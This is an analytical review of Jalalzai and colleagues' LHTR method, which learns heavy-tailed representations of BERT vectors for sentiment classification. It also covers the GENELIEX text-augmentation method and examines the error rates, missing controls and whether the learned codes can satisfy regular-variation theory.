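With the third term weighted at 0.01, each review's classification loss counts about 530 times as much as its discriminator loss. But the gradient of the classification loss shrinks as the predicted probability of the correct label approaches 100%. If the two networks are equally sensitive to changes in the code, the discriminator affects the code more once that probability exceeds roughly 99.9%. So the target could still shape the codes of easy reviews, though the labels dominate for hard ones.

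Matching the target perfectly would require a very wide range of norms. The median norm would be about 131, a quarter of the codes would have norms above about 316, and one in 100 would exceed 9,000. By comparison, the longest of the averaged BERT codes described earlier was less than twice as long as the shortest. The encoder has only about 400,000 weights to produce the wider range.

A referee questioned Jalalzai and colleagues' decision to keep BERT fixed, since most leading methods at the time adjusted all of BERT's weights to the task. Keeping it fixed saves computation and makes it easier to attribute any improvement to the new encoder, but it leaves open whether LHTR would still help with a BERT network trained on the same reviews. Another referee wanted to see how the tail index affects performance. Jalalzai and colleagues tested only logistic targets of this form, which all have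 a tail index of 1, whatever the value of $\delta$.

### A toy example in the plane

In the toy experiment with two bell-shaped clouds of points, the encoder maps one plane to another, so we can compare each point's position before and after encoding. Jalalzai and colleagues trained the encoder on 2,250 of the 3,000 points and tested it on the other 750.

To match the target, the encoder has to stretch the outer part of the data far more than the middle. If a single bell-shaped coordinate had to become a coordinate of the target, with the order of the points unchanged, the values would move as follows:

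| Standard deviations above the mean | Value in the target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 43 |
| 3 | 740 |
| 4 | 32,000 |

With two coordinates, the encoder can also change which points are extreme. That is why the extremes in the learned code were split more evenly between the classes than those in the original plane.

The imbalance in the original plane arises partly because only large positive values count as extreme once the coordinates are standardised. The cloud further up or to the right therefore supplies most of the extremes. For example, in one dimension, if two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, about 96% of the highest quarter of points belong to the class with mean 1. If we ranked the points by their distance from 0 instead, each class would supply half of the top quarter.

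Class balance among the extreme points is useful because the theory requires both classes to remain present far from the origin, but LHTR's objective doesn't enforce it. The discriminator doesn't receive the labels, so the codes could match the target distribution even if every extreme point belonged to the same class. The extreme classifier could then succeed by always predicting that class. The balance seen in the toy example is encouraging, but it may not occur with other data.

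Makhzani and colleagues controlled this by giving the discriminator the class of each point as an extra input, which let them match each digit to its own component of a mixture of ten Gaussians. A version of LHTR with this feature could push each class towards its own heavy-tailed target. That would be closer to the theory, which assumes heavy tails in each class separately.

Jalalzai and colleagues conclude from the plots that the learned codes are close to the target. The plots support this at most for the bulk of the distribution. In the plot of the learned codes, the axes end at about 5 and 7, but roughly a quarter of samples from the target would lie outside that range, and about one in 100 would have a coordinate above 186. Either the learned codes have much too short a tail, or the plot leaves out the longest codes and we can't judge the tail from it.

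### A classifier that may use the norm

LHTR's extreme classifier receives the whole code, including its norm, although the best rule in the limit uses only the angle, which is the code divided by its norm. Jalalzai and colleagues report that a classifier restricted to the angle did worse in unpublished preliminary experiments. They expected the unrestricted classifier to become scale-invariant without being forced to, and they checked this on the reviews afterwards.

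It is reasonable to expect a code to keep its label when scaled up if the code is long. Suppose a classifier labels a code positive when $z_1 - z_2 - 5$ is above zero. The code (10, 6) is negative, but doubling it gives (20, 12), which is positive. If the first coordinate is 1,000, however, scaling up can turn a negative label positive only when the second coordinate is between 995 and 1,000. The constant 5 hardly matters that far from the origin, and the same is true of the constants inside a ReLU network.

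Without figures, we can only guess why the angular classifier did worse. The norm may carry information about the label, which is plausible when a quarter of the data counts as extreme. The restriction may also have made training harder. If a code is 100 times longer, the same small shift changes its angle 100 times less, so an angular classifier gives the encoder very weak gradients for the longest codes. If training was the problem, one could train the encoder as LHTR does and then fit an angular classifier to the finished codes.

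The 2018 error bound, which Jalalzai and colleagues cite as the reason for seeking heavy tails, covers only angular classifiers, so it doesn't apply to a classifier without that restriction. It also assumes that the representation was fixed before the classifier learned from the labels, whereas LHTR trains both at once on the same labels. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee the trained network's performance.

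### A separate classifier for the bulk

Jalalzai and colleagues do not claim that LHTR helps in the bulk, and they recommend discarding its bulk classifier after training. To label a new review, one computes its BERT vector and its code. If the norm of the code exceeds $t$, the extreme classifier labels the review. Otherwise, a standard classifier labels it using the original BERT vector. In the experiments, the standard classifier was a network trained directly on BERT's output, and it made fewer errors in the bulk than LHTR's bulk classifier.

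This makes it less obvious why LHTR trains a bulk classifier, especially one that gets three quarters of the total classification weight. The LHTR paper describes it as an intermediate step towards a good representation. Without it, the encoder would get no information from the labels of three quarters of each batch. Reviews also move between the bulk and extreme regions as the encoder changes, so without the bulk classifier, a review could enter the extreme region before its label had ever affected its code.

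Combining the two classifiers can make predictions jump at the threshold $t$, so two reviews with almost identical codes can get different labels if one has a norm just below $t$ and the other just above it. The top quarter of reviews counts as extreme, which puts the threshold in a well-populated part of the data, so the jump could affect a fair number of reviews. Averaging the two classifiers' probabilities near the threshold would smooth the jump, but it would also make the label there depend on the norm.

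## Did the heavy-tailed code improve sentiment classification and text generation?

On extreme reviews, LHTR made 41% fewer mistakes than an ordinary classifier on the Amazon data and 19% fewer on the Yelp data. It made more mistakes on the other three quarters of the reviews. Jalalzai and colleagues didn't test the same two-classifier system with a bell-shaped target, or with no target, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the heavy tail. Their text generator, GENELIEX, helped a classifier that had few labelled reviews to learn from, but helped much less when there were more.

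### Error rates on Amazon and Yelp

The baseline is a network trained directly on BERT's vectors. About 6,900 Amazon test reviews and 6,100 Yelp test reviews, roughly a quarter of each test set, fell in the extreme region of LHTR's code. The table shows the share of reviews that each method mislabelled. The overall figures weight the error rate in the bulk by three quarters and the error rate in the extremes by one quarter.

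| | Amazon: bulk | Amazon: extreme | Amazon: overall | Yelp: bulk | Yelp: extreme | Yelp: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.085 | 0.135 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.148 | 0.111 |
| LHTR | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.099 | 0.162 | 0.1205 | 0.152 |
| LHTR for extremes, baseline for the bulk | 0.085 | 0.080 | 0.084 | 0.098 | 0.1205 | 0.104 |

In both datasets, the baseline's error rate is more than 50% higher on extreme reviews than on the rest, although it still labels more than 85% of the extreme reviews correctly. Review length, rather than position in the tail, could explain the difference, because extreme reviews tend to be longer and a long review may mix praise with complaints.

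For LHTR, by contrast, extreme reviews are easier to classify than the others. The code can't contain any information that the BERT vector lacks, so if LHTR beats the baseline on these reviews, it must be because the code makes the relevant information easier to learn from.

The new code makes classification worse in the bulk of the data. On Yelp, LHTR mislabels 16.2% of ordinary reviews, compared with 9.8% for the baseline, which is why the authors recommend combining the two. The combination lowers the overall error by 1.4 percentage points on Amazon and 0.7 on Yelp. Clémençon and Sabourin summarise the experiments as showing that LHTR outperforms the baseline models, "particularly in tail regions". This is true of the combination, but LHTR with its own bulk classifier does about as well as the baseline on Amazon overall and makes 37% more mistakes on Yelp.

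### How certain are the gains?

With 6,000 to 7,000 test reviews, each error rate on the extremes has a standard error of about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. If we treat the two methods' errors as independent, the gain is 5.5 points on Amazon, with a standard error of 0.5, and 2.75 points on Yelp, with a standard error of 0.6. Both gains are far too large to be explained by which reviews ended up in the test set. The two methods probably misclassify many of the same reviews, in which case the gains are more certain than this calculation suggests.

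But these standard errors don't account for randomness in training. Training starts from random weights and processes the reviews in random batches, so a second run would produce a different network with a different error rate. Jalalzai and colleagues give a single figure for each method and don't report the variation between runs. If each method's error rate had a standard deviation of one percentage point across runs, the difference between one run of each method would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The Amazon gain would be about four times that, but the Yelp gain only about twice.

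Variation between runs could matter more for LHTR than for an ordinary classifier, because retraining LHTR may also change which reviews count as extreme. Measuring this variation would require training LHTR several times and comparing it with the baseline on the reviews that are extreme in each run.

### The new code or the second classifier?

LHTR changes two things at once, since it learns a new code and trains a separate classifier for the extremes. To separate their effects, Jalalzai and colleagues trained a variant called LHTR1, which learns a new code but uses one classifier for all reviews. The error rates on extreme reviews were as follows:

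| Change | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| From the baseline to LHTR1 (new code) | 0.135 to 0.091 | 0.148 to 0.139 |
| From LHTR1 to LHTR (separate classifier) | 0.091 to 0.080 | 0.139 to 0.1205 |
| Share of the total gain from the new code | 80% | 33% |

Most of the gain on Amazon came with the new code, but most of the gain on Yelp came with the separate classifier. The new code's gain on Yelp is only about 1.4 standard errors by the calculation above, so it may not be real. The separate classifier's gain is about 2.3 standard errors on Amazon and 3 on Yelp, before allowing for differences between runs.

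The settings in the paper's appendix make the comparison harder to interpret. LHTR1's code has 100 numbers, while LHTR's has 150. For LHTR1, the appendix also lists an "X" instead of a value for $\rho_3$, the weight of the term that pushes codes towards the heavy-tailed target. The main text describes LHTR1 as LHTR with a single classifier, which would include that term. If the "X" means that LHTR1 had no such term, then heavy tails did not cause the 4.4-point gain from the new code on Amazon. Going from LHTR1 to LHTR would then add the heavy-tailed target, the second classifier and 50 more numbers in the code at once.

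Even without this problem, the share of the improvement credited to each step depends on the order in which the steps are added. A separate classifier might help a lot when added to BERT's vectors but only a little once the new code is in place. An easy experiment could test this by using LHTR's norms to pick out the extreme reviews and training a classifier on the BERT vectors of those reviews alone.

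### Comparisons with and without a heavy tail

The simplest missing control is LHTR with two classifiers and $\rho_3 = 0$, which removes the training pressure towards a target distribution. If its error on extreme Amazon reviews were also near 8%, the heavy-tailed target would be unnecessary for accuracy. A higher error would be harder to interpret, because without a target, the quarter of reviews whose codes have the largest norms could be nearly arbitrary, and a separate classifier for an arbitrary quarter has no advantage.

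Replacing the logistic target with a Gaussian one would be a better test, because the rest of the method, including the discriminator, could stay the same. The two targets imply very different norms. If a code's 150 coordinates were independent standard Gaussian variables, its largest coordinate would have a median of 2.6, a 75th percentile of 2.9 and a 99th percentile of 3.8. Under LHTR's target, these values are 131, 316 and about 9,000. If heavy tails help, LHTR should beat the Gaussian version on extreme reviews, and its advantage should grow as the threshold rises.

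The logistic and Gaussian versions would each have their own extreme reviews, and one set might be easier to classify than the other. Comparing each version's error only on its own extremes could therefore be misleading. It would be fairer to test both versions on both sets, and also to compare their overall error when each is combined with the baseline.

Two of the four referees said LHTR differs from similar methods mainly in using a heavy-tailed distribution instead of a Gaussian, but none of the four asked for this comparison.

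A third control would test whether any second network could produce the same gain. Suppose classifiers A and B each mislabel 10% of all reviews. A mislabels only 4% of the quarter on which it is most confident and 12% of the rest, while B mislabels 10% of both. Using A for its confident quarter and B for the rest gives an error of

$$0.25 \times 4\% + 0.75 \times 10\% = 8.5\%.$$

This combination performs better than either classifier alone, and the improvement doesn't depend on heavy tails. The Amazon results look similar, since the two methods perform about equally well overall and combining them beats both. LHTR's norm may reflect its confidence, because training tends to lengthen the codes that a classifier labels correctly.

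The baseline does worse on the extreme reviews than on the rest, which is some evidence against this explanation. If LHTR's norm only measured confidence, the baseline should also do well on them, because reviews that are easy for one classifier are usually easy for others. So LHTR seems to have learned something about these reviews that the baseline did not, whether or not the heavy tail is the reason. A comparison with a pair of ordinary networks, where the confidence of one determines which of the two is used, would show how much of the overall gain comes from switching alone.

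### Do labels change when codes grow?

Jalalzai and colleagues multiplied the codes of extreme test reviews by factors from 1 to 20 to check whether LHTR's extreme classifier had become scale-invariant without being constrained to be. The predicted labels did not change.

LHTR mislabels 8% of extreme Amazon reviews, and those reviews keep their wrong labels at every scaling factor. A classifier that labelled every review positive would also pass this test, so the result is only informative alongside the error rates. The result matters for GENELIEX because it relies on longer codes keeping their labels.

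### Writing new reviews by scaling codes

Data augmentation means adding artificial examples to a training set. For text, common methods replace, swap or delete individual words, which can produce ungrammatical sentences or change their meaning. GENELIEX changes the code instead, and it needs no dictionary of synonyms or other outside resource. It uses a decoder, a network that turns codes back into text, and works as follows:

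1. Compute the code of a labelled review and check that it is extreme.
2. Multiply the code by a factor between 1 and 1.5.
3. Decode the result into a new text.
4. Give the new text the label of the original review.

For example, multiplying a code that begins (400, 30, 12) by 1.5 gives one that begins (600, 45, 18) and has the same direction. With a tail index of 1, about two thirds of the codes with norms above 400 also have norms above 600, so the new code isn't unusually long for an extreme one. GENELIEX therefore mostly produces codes in the region where extreme training reviews already lie.

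The fourth step requires the decoder, as well as the classifier, to preserve the label when a code is scaled. The classifier labels codes, but the artificial example is a text, and the decoder might produce a positive text from a code that the classifier labels negative. The original label would then be wrong for the new text. One could check for this by encoding the new text and comparing its code with the scaled one, or by asking people to read the text.

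In the rewritten reviews that Jalalzai and colleagues print, the meaning drifts further from the original as the factor grows. In an invented example, a complaint about a slow waiter might become a complaint about cold food at a factor of 1.2, and about an overpriced meal at 1.5. All three are negative, so the sentiment label would still be right, but a label for the topic of the complaint could be wrong.

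Some of the drift may not come from scaling. A code of 150 numbers can't record every detail of a long review, so the decoder has to fill in some content even when the scaling factor is 1. Training a classifier on texts decoded from unscaled codes would show whether scaling adds anything beyond this loose paraphrasing.

### Did the new reviews help?

Jalalzai and colleagues trained a classifier on a smaller and a larger set of original reviews, with and without the generated reviews added. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of reviews the classifier labels positive that really are positive with the share of all positive reviews that it finds. A perfect score is 100.

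| Original training data | F1 without GENELIEX | F1 with GENELIEX |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, smaller set | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Amazon, larger set | 93.3 | 94.0 |
| Yelp, smaller set | 86.7 | 88.4 |
| Yelp, larger set | 94.1 | 94.2 |

With the smaller sets, GENELIEX raises the score by 2.3 points on Amazon and 1.7 on Yelp. Using the larger sets of real reviews instead raises it by 9.3 and 7.4 points, so GENELIEX provides roughly a quarter of that benefit without anyone labeling more reviews. With the larger sets, its gains shrink to 0.7 and 0.1 points. On a test set of 10,000 reviews, a score near 94 would have a sampling error of about a quarter of a point, so a gain of 0.1 would be indistinguishable from none.

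These scores cover all test reviews. A referee for the paper by Jalalzai and colleagues asked whether they had separated extreme reviews from the others and, after reading their reply, still suggested adding that comparison to the table. Without it, we can't tell whether examples generated in the extreme region improve the labeling of extreme reviews or mainly help with ordinary ones.

Human raters also judged whether texts from GENELIEX and two existing augmentation methods were coherent and kept the sentiment of the original. Jalalzai and colleagues measured the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement was low on Amazon and higher on Yelp. Another referee observed that raters found GENELIEX's texts more coherent only where agreement was higher.

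The Yelp ratings therefore support GENELIEX, but the Amazon ratings are too unreliable to show much either way. Clémençon and Sabourin overstate the results when they describe "consistent improvements" in both the scores and the qualitative measures, given the Amazon ratings and the gain of only 0.1 points on the larger Yelp set.

### Objections and later work

All four referees of the paper by Jalalzai and colleagues were favourable, and the summary of their reviews called the contribution sound and meaningful. Their main objections concerned how far the results would generalise. One referee questioned the decision to keep BERT fixed, and thought that LHTR's losses could also be used to train BERT's own weights, but was unsure whether they would work as well. A BERT trained on the task might also learn to handle extreme reviews without LHTR, leaving less room for improvement.

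The experiments tested only sentiment, using two collections of customer reviews. The same referee pointed out that in other tasks, such as finding the names of people and places in a text, the answer depends on a few words and not clearly on the text's length. Since extreme reviews tend to be longer, a large norm might pick out a less useful set of inputs in those tasks. Another referee doubted that the augmentation would help across a range of tasks, noting that simple rules such as keeping only the most frequent words often improve results and reduce the computation needed for training.

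That referee also saw LHTR as a way to handle rare words better. Clémençon and Sabourin give the related motivation that word frequencies are heavy-tailed and encoders such as BERT overlook this. But LHTR defines extremes by the norm of a whole review's code, and a review full of rare words doesn't necessarily have a large norm. The closest evidence is that extreme reviews are harder for a language model to predict, which may be partly due to rare words, but also to length or unusual phrasing. The error rates above don't show whether LHTR handles rare words better than the baseline.

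A brief search of preprints and the web in October 2026 found no independent replication of either method and no version built on a newer language model. The search did not cover every work that cites the paper, so such work may exist. Clémençon and Sabourin mention none in their 2026 survey's account of LHTR, and they note that BERT was state of the art when the work appeared.

LHTR does not depend on BERT. It could even take vectors from an encoder whose outputs all have the same norm, because it computes a new code with its own norms. It is unclear whether LHTR would still reduce errors with another encoder, since a classifier using a stronger one might already make fewer mistakes on long or unusual reviews.

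## Do learned codes have the tails that the theory requires?

Strictly speaking, no code computed from BERT can have a power-law tail, because BERT accepts only finitely many texts, so the norms of their codes have a maximum. A power law could still hold over a wide range of norms, which may be all that a classifier needs, but the published checks on LHTR's codes don't show how wide that range is. In some directions, ordinary networks have heavier tails than a normal distribution, though much lighter ones than LHTR's target distribution.

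### The test on BERT

If a vector is regularly varying, its norm and angle are nearly independent above a high threshold. Jalalzai and colleagues looked for this independence in BERT's vectors and in LHTR's codes. They took 1,000 texts from Amazon and 1,000 from Yelp, and for the extreme texts they tested whether the norm correlated with each coordinate of the angle. This gives one p-value per coordinate, or 768 for BERT and 150 for LHTR on each dataset.

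Without correlation, the p-values would be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. The paper shows them only as histograms. LHTR's p-values tended to be larger than BERT's, especially on Yelp, which suggests weaker correlations. The paper concludes that BERT's vectors don't seem to be regularly varying, and that its experiments demonstrate a heavy-tailed distribution for LHTR's codes.

The correlation test can't support that second claim, because light-tailed vectors can pass it too. For example, if a vector has 150 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, its norm has zero correlation with every coordinate of its angle, because flipping the sign of one coordinate leaves the norm unchanged and gives an equally likely vector. But the norm's tail is far too light for regular variation.

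The paper uses Pearson's correlation, which also works badly when the norms really are heavy-tailed. With a tail index of 1, the longest code accounts on average for more than half of the sum of the squared norms. If it accounted for nearly all of the sum, the test would find a correlation at the 5% level only when that code's angle coordinate was at least about two standard deviations from the average. The other extreme codes would hardly matter. LHTR's larger p-values could therefore partly reflect a weaker test. Using the ranks or logarithms of the norms would largely avoid this problem.

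The negative result for BERT is more informative, but it also has limits. Suppose we add 50 to the first coordinate of every vector from a regularly varying distribution. The result is still regularly varying, because 50 is negligible next to a norm of 100,000. But at norms around 100, the shift changes the direction noticeably, and more so for shorter vectors. A test at that threshold could find a correlation between norm and direction that disappears at larger norms.

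The test also seems to have used BERT's raw coordinates, since the paper describes rank standardisation only for the toy example. Clémençon and Sabourin explain that standardisation can make a vector regularly varying, so the test doesn't rule out applying the 2018 method to rank-transformed BERT vectors.

The LHTR codes in this test came from a different network than the one used for the main results. It was trained on 750 texts, with a weight of 0.001 on the heavy-tailed target, a tenth of the weight in the main experiments. The paper reports no such test for the codes of the larger network.

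### Outlier dimensions

Transformers, the family of networks to which BERT belongs, often have outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with much larger values than the others. Outlier dimensions are different from heavy tails, although the two can look alike. A coordinate with a heavy tail is occasionally huge compared with its own usual size, whereas an outlier dimension may be large for every input and hardly vary.

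For example, suppose one coordinate is normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 0.5, while the other 767 stay between −2 and 2. If the norm is the largest coordinate, it always equals this one. The norm almost never exceeds 12, so its tail is light. But in a single histogram of all 768 coordinates' values, those near 10 form a small cluster far from the rest, which someone might mistake for a heavy tail.

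An outlier dimension can also produce the correlations that the BERT test detects. Suppose another coordinate has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and varies independently of the outlier. Its angle coordinate is its value divided by the outlier's, so it falls as the norm rises. Among the quarter of texts with the largest norms, the correlation between the angle coordinate and the norm would be about −0.22, which gives a p-value of about 0.0003 with 250 such texts.

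Such a vector isn't regularly varying, so the test would correctly reject it. But the correlation would come from the fixed offsets of two coordinates, and subtracting each coordinate's average before the test would remove most of it. Jalalzai and colleagues don't report whether they subtracted the averages, or whether a few coordinates dominated BERT's norm.

Very large activations don't prove that a code has the required tails either. If one coordinate jumped to 1,000 for 1% of texts and stayed near 1 for the rest, the distribution of norms would have a second cluster but no power-law tail. To test for a power law, we need to measure how often the coordinate exceeds 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000.

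### Heavier-than-Gaussian projections in 36 networks

Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, measured tails in 36 trained networks for images, sound and text. They first rescaled every coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so an outlier dimension that is merely large can't produce their result.

They computed each class's centroid, the average vector of its members, and measured how far each member deviates from it in the direction of other classes' centroids. For a photograph of a leopard, one such projection is the deviation towards the average jaguar. A large enough deviation makes the photograph look more like a jaguar than a leopard, so the tails of these projections affect accuracy directly.

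A theory that assumed Gaussian projections predicted an average accuracy of 73.4% across the networks, compared with an actual 67.2%. The projections were large more often than the theory allowed. Avidan and colleagues described their positive values with a Student's t distribution, whose density is

$$p(s) \propto (a^2 + s^2)^{-\nu/2}.$$

For large $s$, this density falls as $s^{-\nu}$, so the probability of exceeding $s$ falls as $s^{-(\nu-1)}$ and the tail index is $\nu - 1$. The table gives the tail indices for some of the fitted values, with LHTR's target for comparison.

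| | Fitted $\nu$ | Tail index | Exceedances left when a high threshold doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-g (images) | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15% |
| SSLAM (sound) | 7.9 | 6.9 | 0.8% |
| BERT-large (text) | 10.1 | 9.1 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (text) | 21.9 | 20.9 | 0.00005% |
| LHTR's target | – | 1 | 50% |

If we take these fits at face value, BERT's projections have a much lighter tail than LHTR's target. The comparison is loose because BERT-large produces 1,024 numbers instead of 768, and because Avidan and colleagues used its output for single masked words in children's stories.

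The exponent also varies between layers of one network. In Qwen3-32B, a language model with 64 layers, $\nu$ was 11.4 at layer 61 and 98.5 at the last layer, where the distribution is practically Gaussian. In both network families that the study compared across sizes, the larger networks tended to have heavier tails. The study could not directly link this to their higher accuracy.

The fit used all the positive projections, including the many small ones, rather than only those above a high threshold. This matters because a distribution can be more peaked than a Gaussian without having a power-law tail. The Laplace distribution has an exponential tail, yet it has the same kurtosis (a common measure of tail weight) as a Student's t distribution with $\nu = 6$. A fitted $\nu$ of 10 is therefore weak evidence for a power law.

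This is not a flaw in the study, which needed only a summary of how often large projections occur. The fitted $1/\nu$ served that purpose well, since its correlation with the size of the correction needed by the Gaussian theory was 0.90.

### Why heavy projections are not enough

Even if every projection the study measured followed an exact power law, the whole vector might not be regularly varying. Regular variation also requires the distribution of the vector's direction to converge as its length grows, and measuring each projection separately can't show whether it does.

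As an example with two coordinates, let $V_1$ be standard Pareto, and divide its possible values into ranges from 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on, coloured alternately red and blue, starting with red. If $V_1$ falls in a red range, set $V_2 = V_1$. If it falls in a blue range, draw $V_2$ independently from the standard Pareto distribution restricted to the blue ranges. Each coordinate is then exactly standard Pareto.

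Given that $V_1$ exceeds 10,000, $V_2$ also exceeds it with probability of about 91%. This probability drops to about 9% at 100,000, returns to 91% at one million, and never converges as the threshold grows. The pair therefore has no limit measure, although any test on either coordinate alone would show a perfect power law.

Real networks are unlikely to alternate like this, but the directions of their long codes could drift with the norm. Avidan and colleagues combined projections onto 20 rival centroids per class into one fit, so their exponents don't show whether those directions share a tail index. The classification theorem requires heavy tails in each class, and the study measured deviations within each class, so in this respect it is closer to the theorem than the usual measurements on codes are.

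### The longest possible code

The next few arguments about LHTR are deductions from how the method works, not measurements of its codes.

BERT reads at most 512 tokens at a time from a vocabulary of about 30,000, so it has finitely many possible inputs. Each input has one code, which means there is a largest norm $M$, and the probability of exceeding any threshold above $M$ is zero. For those thresholds, the ratio that defines regular variation is zero divided by zero, and the theory's limit, in which the threshold goes to infinity, doesn't exist for these codes.

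Many quantities that statisticians model with power laws are also bounded. No insurance claim can exceed the world's wealth, but a power law may describe claims well over the range that matters to an insurer. For LHTR, the useful question is how far the power law could extend.

BERT's normalisation suggests that its codes lack the heavy tails the theory requires. The final layer rescales the 768 numbers for each token to a fixed mean and variance, then applies a fixed gain and offset to each coordinate, so the outputs can't vary much in norm. In the averaged BERT codes described earlier, the largest norm was 13.3, so no two codes were more than 26.6 apart.

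LHTR's target distribution has a median norm of 131, and its top 1% of norms are above about 9,000. The encoder's inputs are at most 26.6 apart, so to match both figures it must stretch some distance by a factor of at least $(9{,}000 - 131)/26.6 \approx 333$. This is a factor of about 7 for each of its three layers, which seems feasible. To match the target up to the norm that one code in a million exceeds, about 91 million, it would need a factor of about 150 per layer. BERT's vectors tend to point in similar directions, so the actual distances are smaller and the required factors larger.

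A power law that extends to the top 1% therefore looks possible, while one that extends to the top millionth would need unusually large weights. LHTR also uses weight decay, which discourages large weights. (The paper gives its strength as $10^5$, presumably a misprint for $10^{-5}$.)

### Networks with limited stretch

A map is Lipschitz if, for some number $L$, it never stretches the distance between two points by more than a factor of $L$. Networks built from matrix multiplications and ReLUs are Lipschitz, as are networks with most other common units. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini et al., 2020) showed that Lipschitz maps can't turn light tails into heavy ones.

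The reason is simple. If an encoder $f$ is Lipschitz, then $\|f(x)\| \leq \|f(0)\| + L\|x\|$, so a code longer than $t$ must come from an input longer than $(t - \|f(0)\|)/L$. Therefore

$$P(\|f(X)\| > t) \leq P\left(\|X\| > \frac{t - \|f(0)\|}{L}\right).$$

Suppose the input is a single standard Gaussian number, $f(0) = 0$ and $L = 100$. The probability that the code exceeds 400 in size is at most about 0.00006, the probability that the input lies more than four standard deviations from zero. Doubling the threshold to 800 reduces this bound to about $10^{-15}$, whereas under a power law with index 1 it would only halve the probability. A larger $L$ allows larger codes but doesn't change the shape of the bound.

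The result applies directly to the toy experiment of Jalalzai and colleagues, where the inputs follow a mixture of Gaussians. If the encoder is Lipschitz, the codes can't be regularly varying, however well training works. They can approximate the target only up to some distance. For a single coordinate, the target requires a value of about 3.5 million at five standard deviations. A ReLU encoder that matched the target at three and four standard deviations and continued in a straight line would reach only about 63,000.

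The toy experiment could not show this failure because it had only 3,000 points, and a Gaussian coordinate exceeds five standard deviations only about once in 3.5 million draws. Within the range of the data, a network with enough bends could match the target closely.

### What the objective rewards

The stretch factors show what an encoder could do if training asked for it, but LHTR's objective gives it little reason to get the far tail right. Suppose that the codes follow the target $p$ exactly, except that the encoder moves a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them somewhere else. We can write the target as a mixture of the part that stays, $p_0$, and the part that moves, $p_1$:

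$$p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_0 + \varepsilon\,p_1, \qquad q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_0 + \varepsilon\,r,$$

where $r$ is the new distribution of the moved codes. The Jensen–Shannon distance between two mixtures with the same weights is at most the weighted average of the distances between their parts. Since this distance is never more than $\ln 2$,

$$D_{JS}(q,p) \leq (1-\varepsilon)\,D_{JS}(p_0,p_0) + \varepsilon\,D_{JS}(r,p_1) \leq \varepsilon \ln 2.$$

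If the encoder shortened every code in the top 1% so that no norm exceeded 9,000, the codes would no longer follow a power law beyond that point, but the distance would rise by at most 0.0069. LHTR multiplies the distance by 0.01, so the penalty would rise by at most 0.00007. Mislabelling one more ordinary review in every 58,000 would raise the stated objective by as much.

Training on batches makes the far tail even harder to learn. In a batch of 256, only two or three of the target samples have norms above 9,000, and a sample with a norm in the top 0.01% appears about once every 39 batches. The discriminator can easily learn to recognise such samples, but the encoder adjusts only to the discriminator's output at the codes the encoder already produces. If none of those codes are that far out, the encoder learns little about the target's distribution there.

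The bound is much weaker for larger parts of the distribution. It is 0.17 at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, so the objective can penalize misplacing the top quarter as a whole. LHTR may therefore match the target reasonably well around its threshold but poorly far beyond it.

### What would still be missing after a perfect match

Even if LHTR matched its target exactly, the theorem on the best classifier wouldn't apply, because it requires regular variation in each class and a label probability that converges uniformly to a function of the angle. LHTR's objective concerns only the distribution of all codes together. Jalalzai and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and say it is an open question how to enforce these conditions.

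The coloured ranges from the earlier example show why the overall distribution isn't enough. Suppose the norm is standard Pareto and independent of the angle, and a code is positive if its norm falls in a red range and negative otherwise. About 91% of codes with norms above 10,000 are positive, but only 9% of those above 100,000 are. Neither class is regularly varying, although the norms of all the codes together follow an exact power law. The discriminator never receives the labels, so it couldn't detect this.

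The classification losses somewhat discourage such an arrangement, since it would be hard for an extreme classifier to learn. But a classifier can use the norm, so the encoder could place positive reviews at one distance and negative reviews at another in the same direction. This would lower the training loss just as well as separating the classes by angle.

Uniform convergence is even harder to enforce because it has to hold in every direction, including those where no training code lies, and no finite sample can confirm that it does. The later theory for regression needs convergence only on average, which is more plausible for a trained network, but it still requires a limit to exist.

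### Constant labels as evidence

Jalalzai and colleagues also point out that LHTR's extreme classifier keeps the same label when a vector is scaled up, whereas the labels from classifiers trained on BERT's vectors sometimes changed. They plot one Yelp text whose label changes from negative to positive.

This contrast could arise without regular variation. A ReLU classifier's label settles along almost any ray, and a code that is already long is more likely to be past the point where it settles. If LHTR's codes are much longer than BERT's vectors, we would expect more constant labels even if their norms had an upper bound. (The authors don't say whether their classifiers use ReLUs.)

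One could check this by multiplying BERT's vectors by 100 and repeating the test with the same classifier. If the labels became constant, the original contrast would reflect the lengths of the vectors more than their tails.

The labels from LHTR1, the variant with a single classifier for all codes, also changed. The paper's settings are ambiguous about whether LHTR1 was trained towards the heavy-tailed target. If it was, its failure suggests that a code trained towards that target isn't enough to keep labels constant. If it wasn't, the comparison can't separate the effect of the target from that of the second classifier.

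### Better checks

The simplest check needs no new data. The authors compared error rates on nested groups of test reviews, those with norms above $t$ and above increasing multiples of $t$, and the sizes of these groups would show the shape of the tail. If LHTR's codes followed the target, about 54% of the 6,900 extreme Amazon reviews would have norms above $2t$, and 11% above $10t$. If the codes were like the averaged BERT vectors, none would exceed $2t$.

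Estimating the tail index at several thresholds would make fuller use of the same information. The table gives the value of $\gamma$ (one divided by the tail index) that the Hill estimator would approach with many codes. One column is for codes that follow LHTR's target exactly. The other is for codes that follow it only up to a norm of about 9,000, with longer codes shortened to that norm.

| Share of codes above the threshold | Exact target | Target with the top 1% cut |
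|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| 5% | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| 2% | 1.01 | 0.50 |

At LHTR's threshold, both sets of codes appear to have a tail index close to 1. The difference becomes obvious only at higher thresholds. The top 2% of the Amazon test set would contain about 550 reviews, enough to distinguish a tail index of 1.01 from one of 0.50.

The Hill estimator can't identify a light or bounded tail by itself, because it is positive for any data. Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution as well would be better, since its shape parameter can be zero or negative. A single estimate from the top quarter of the data would not be convincing with either method.

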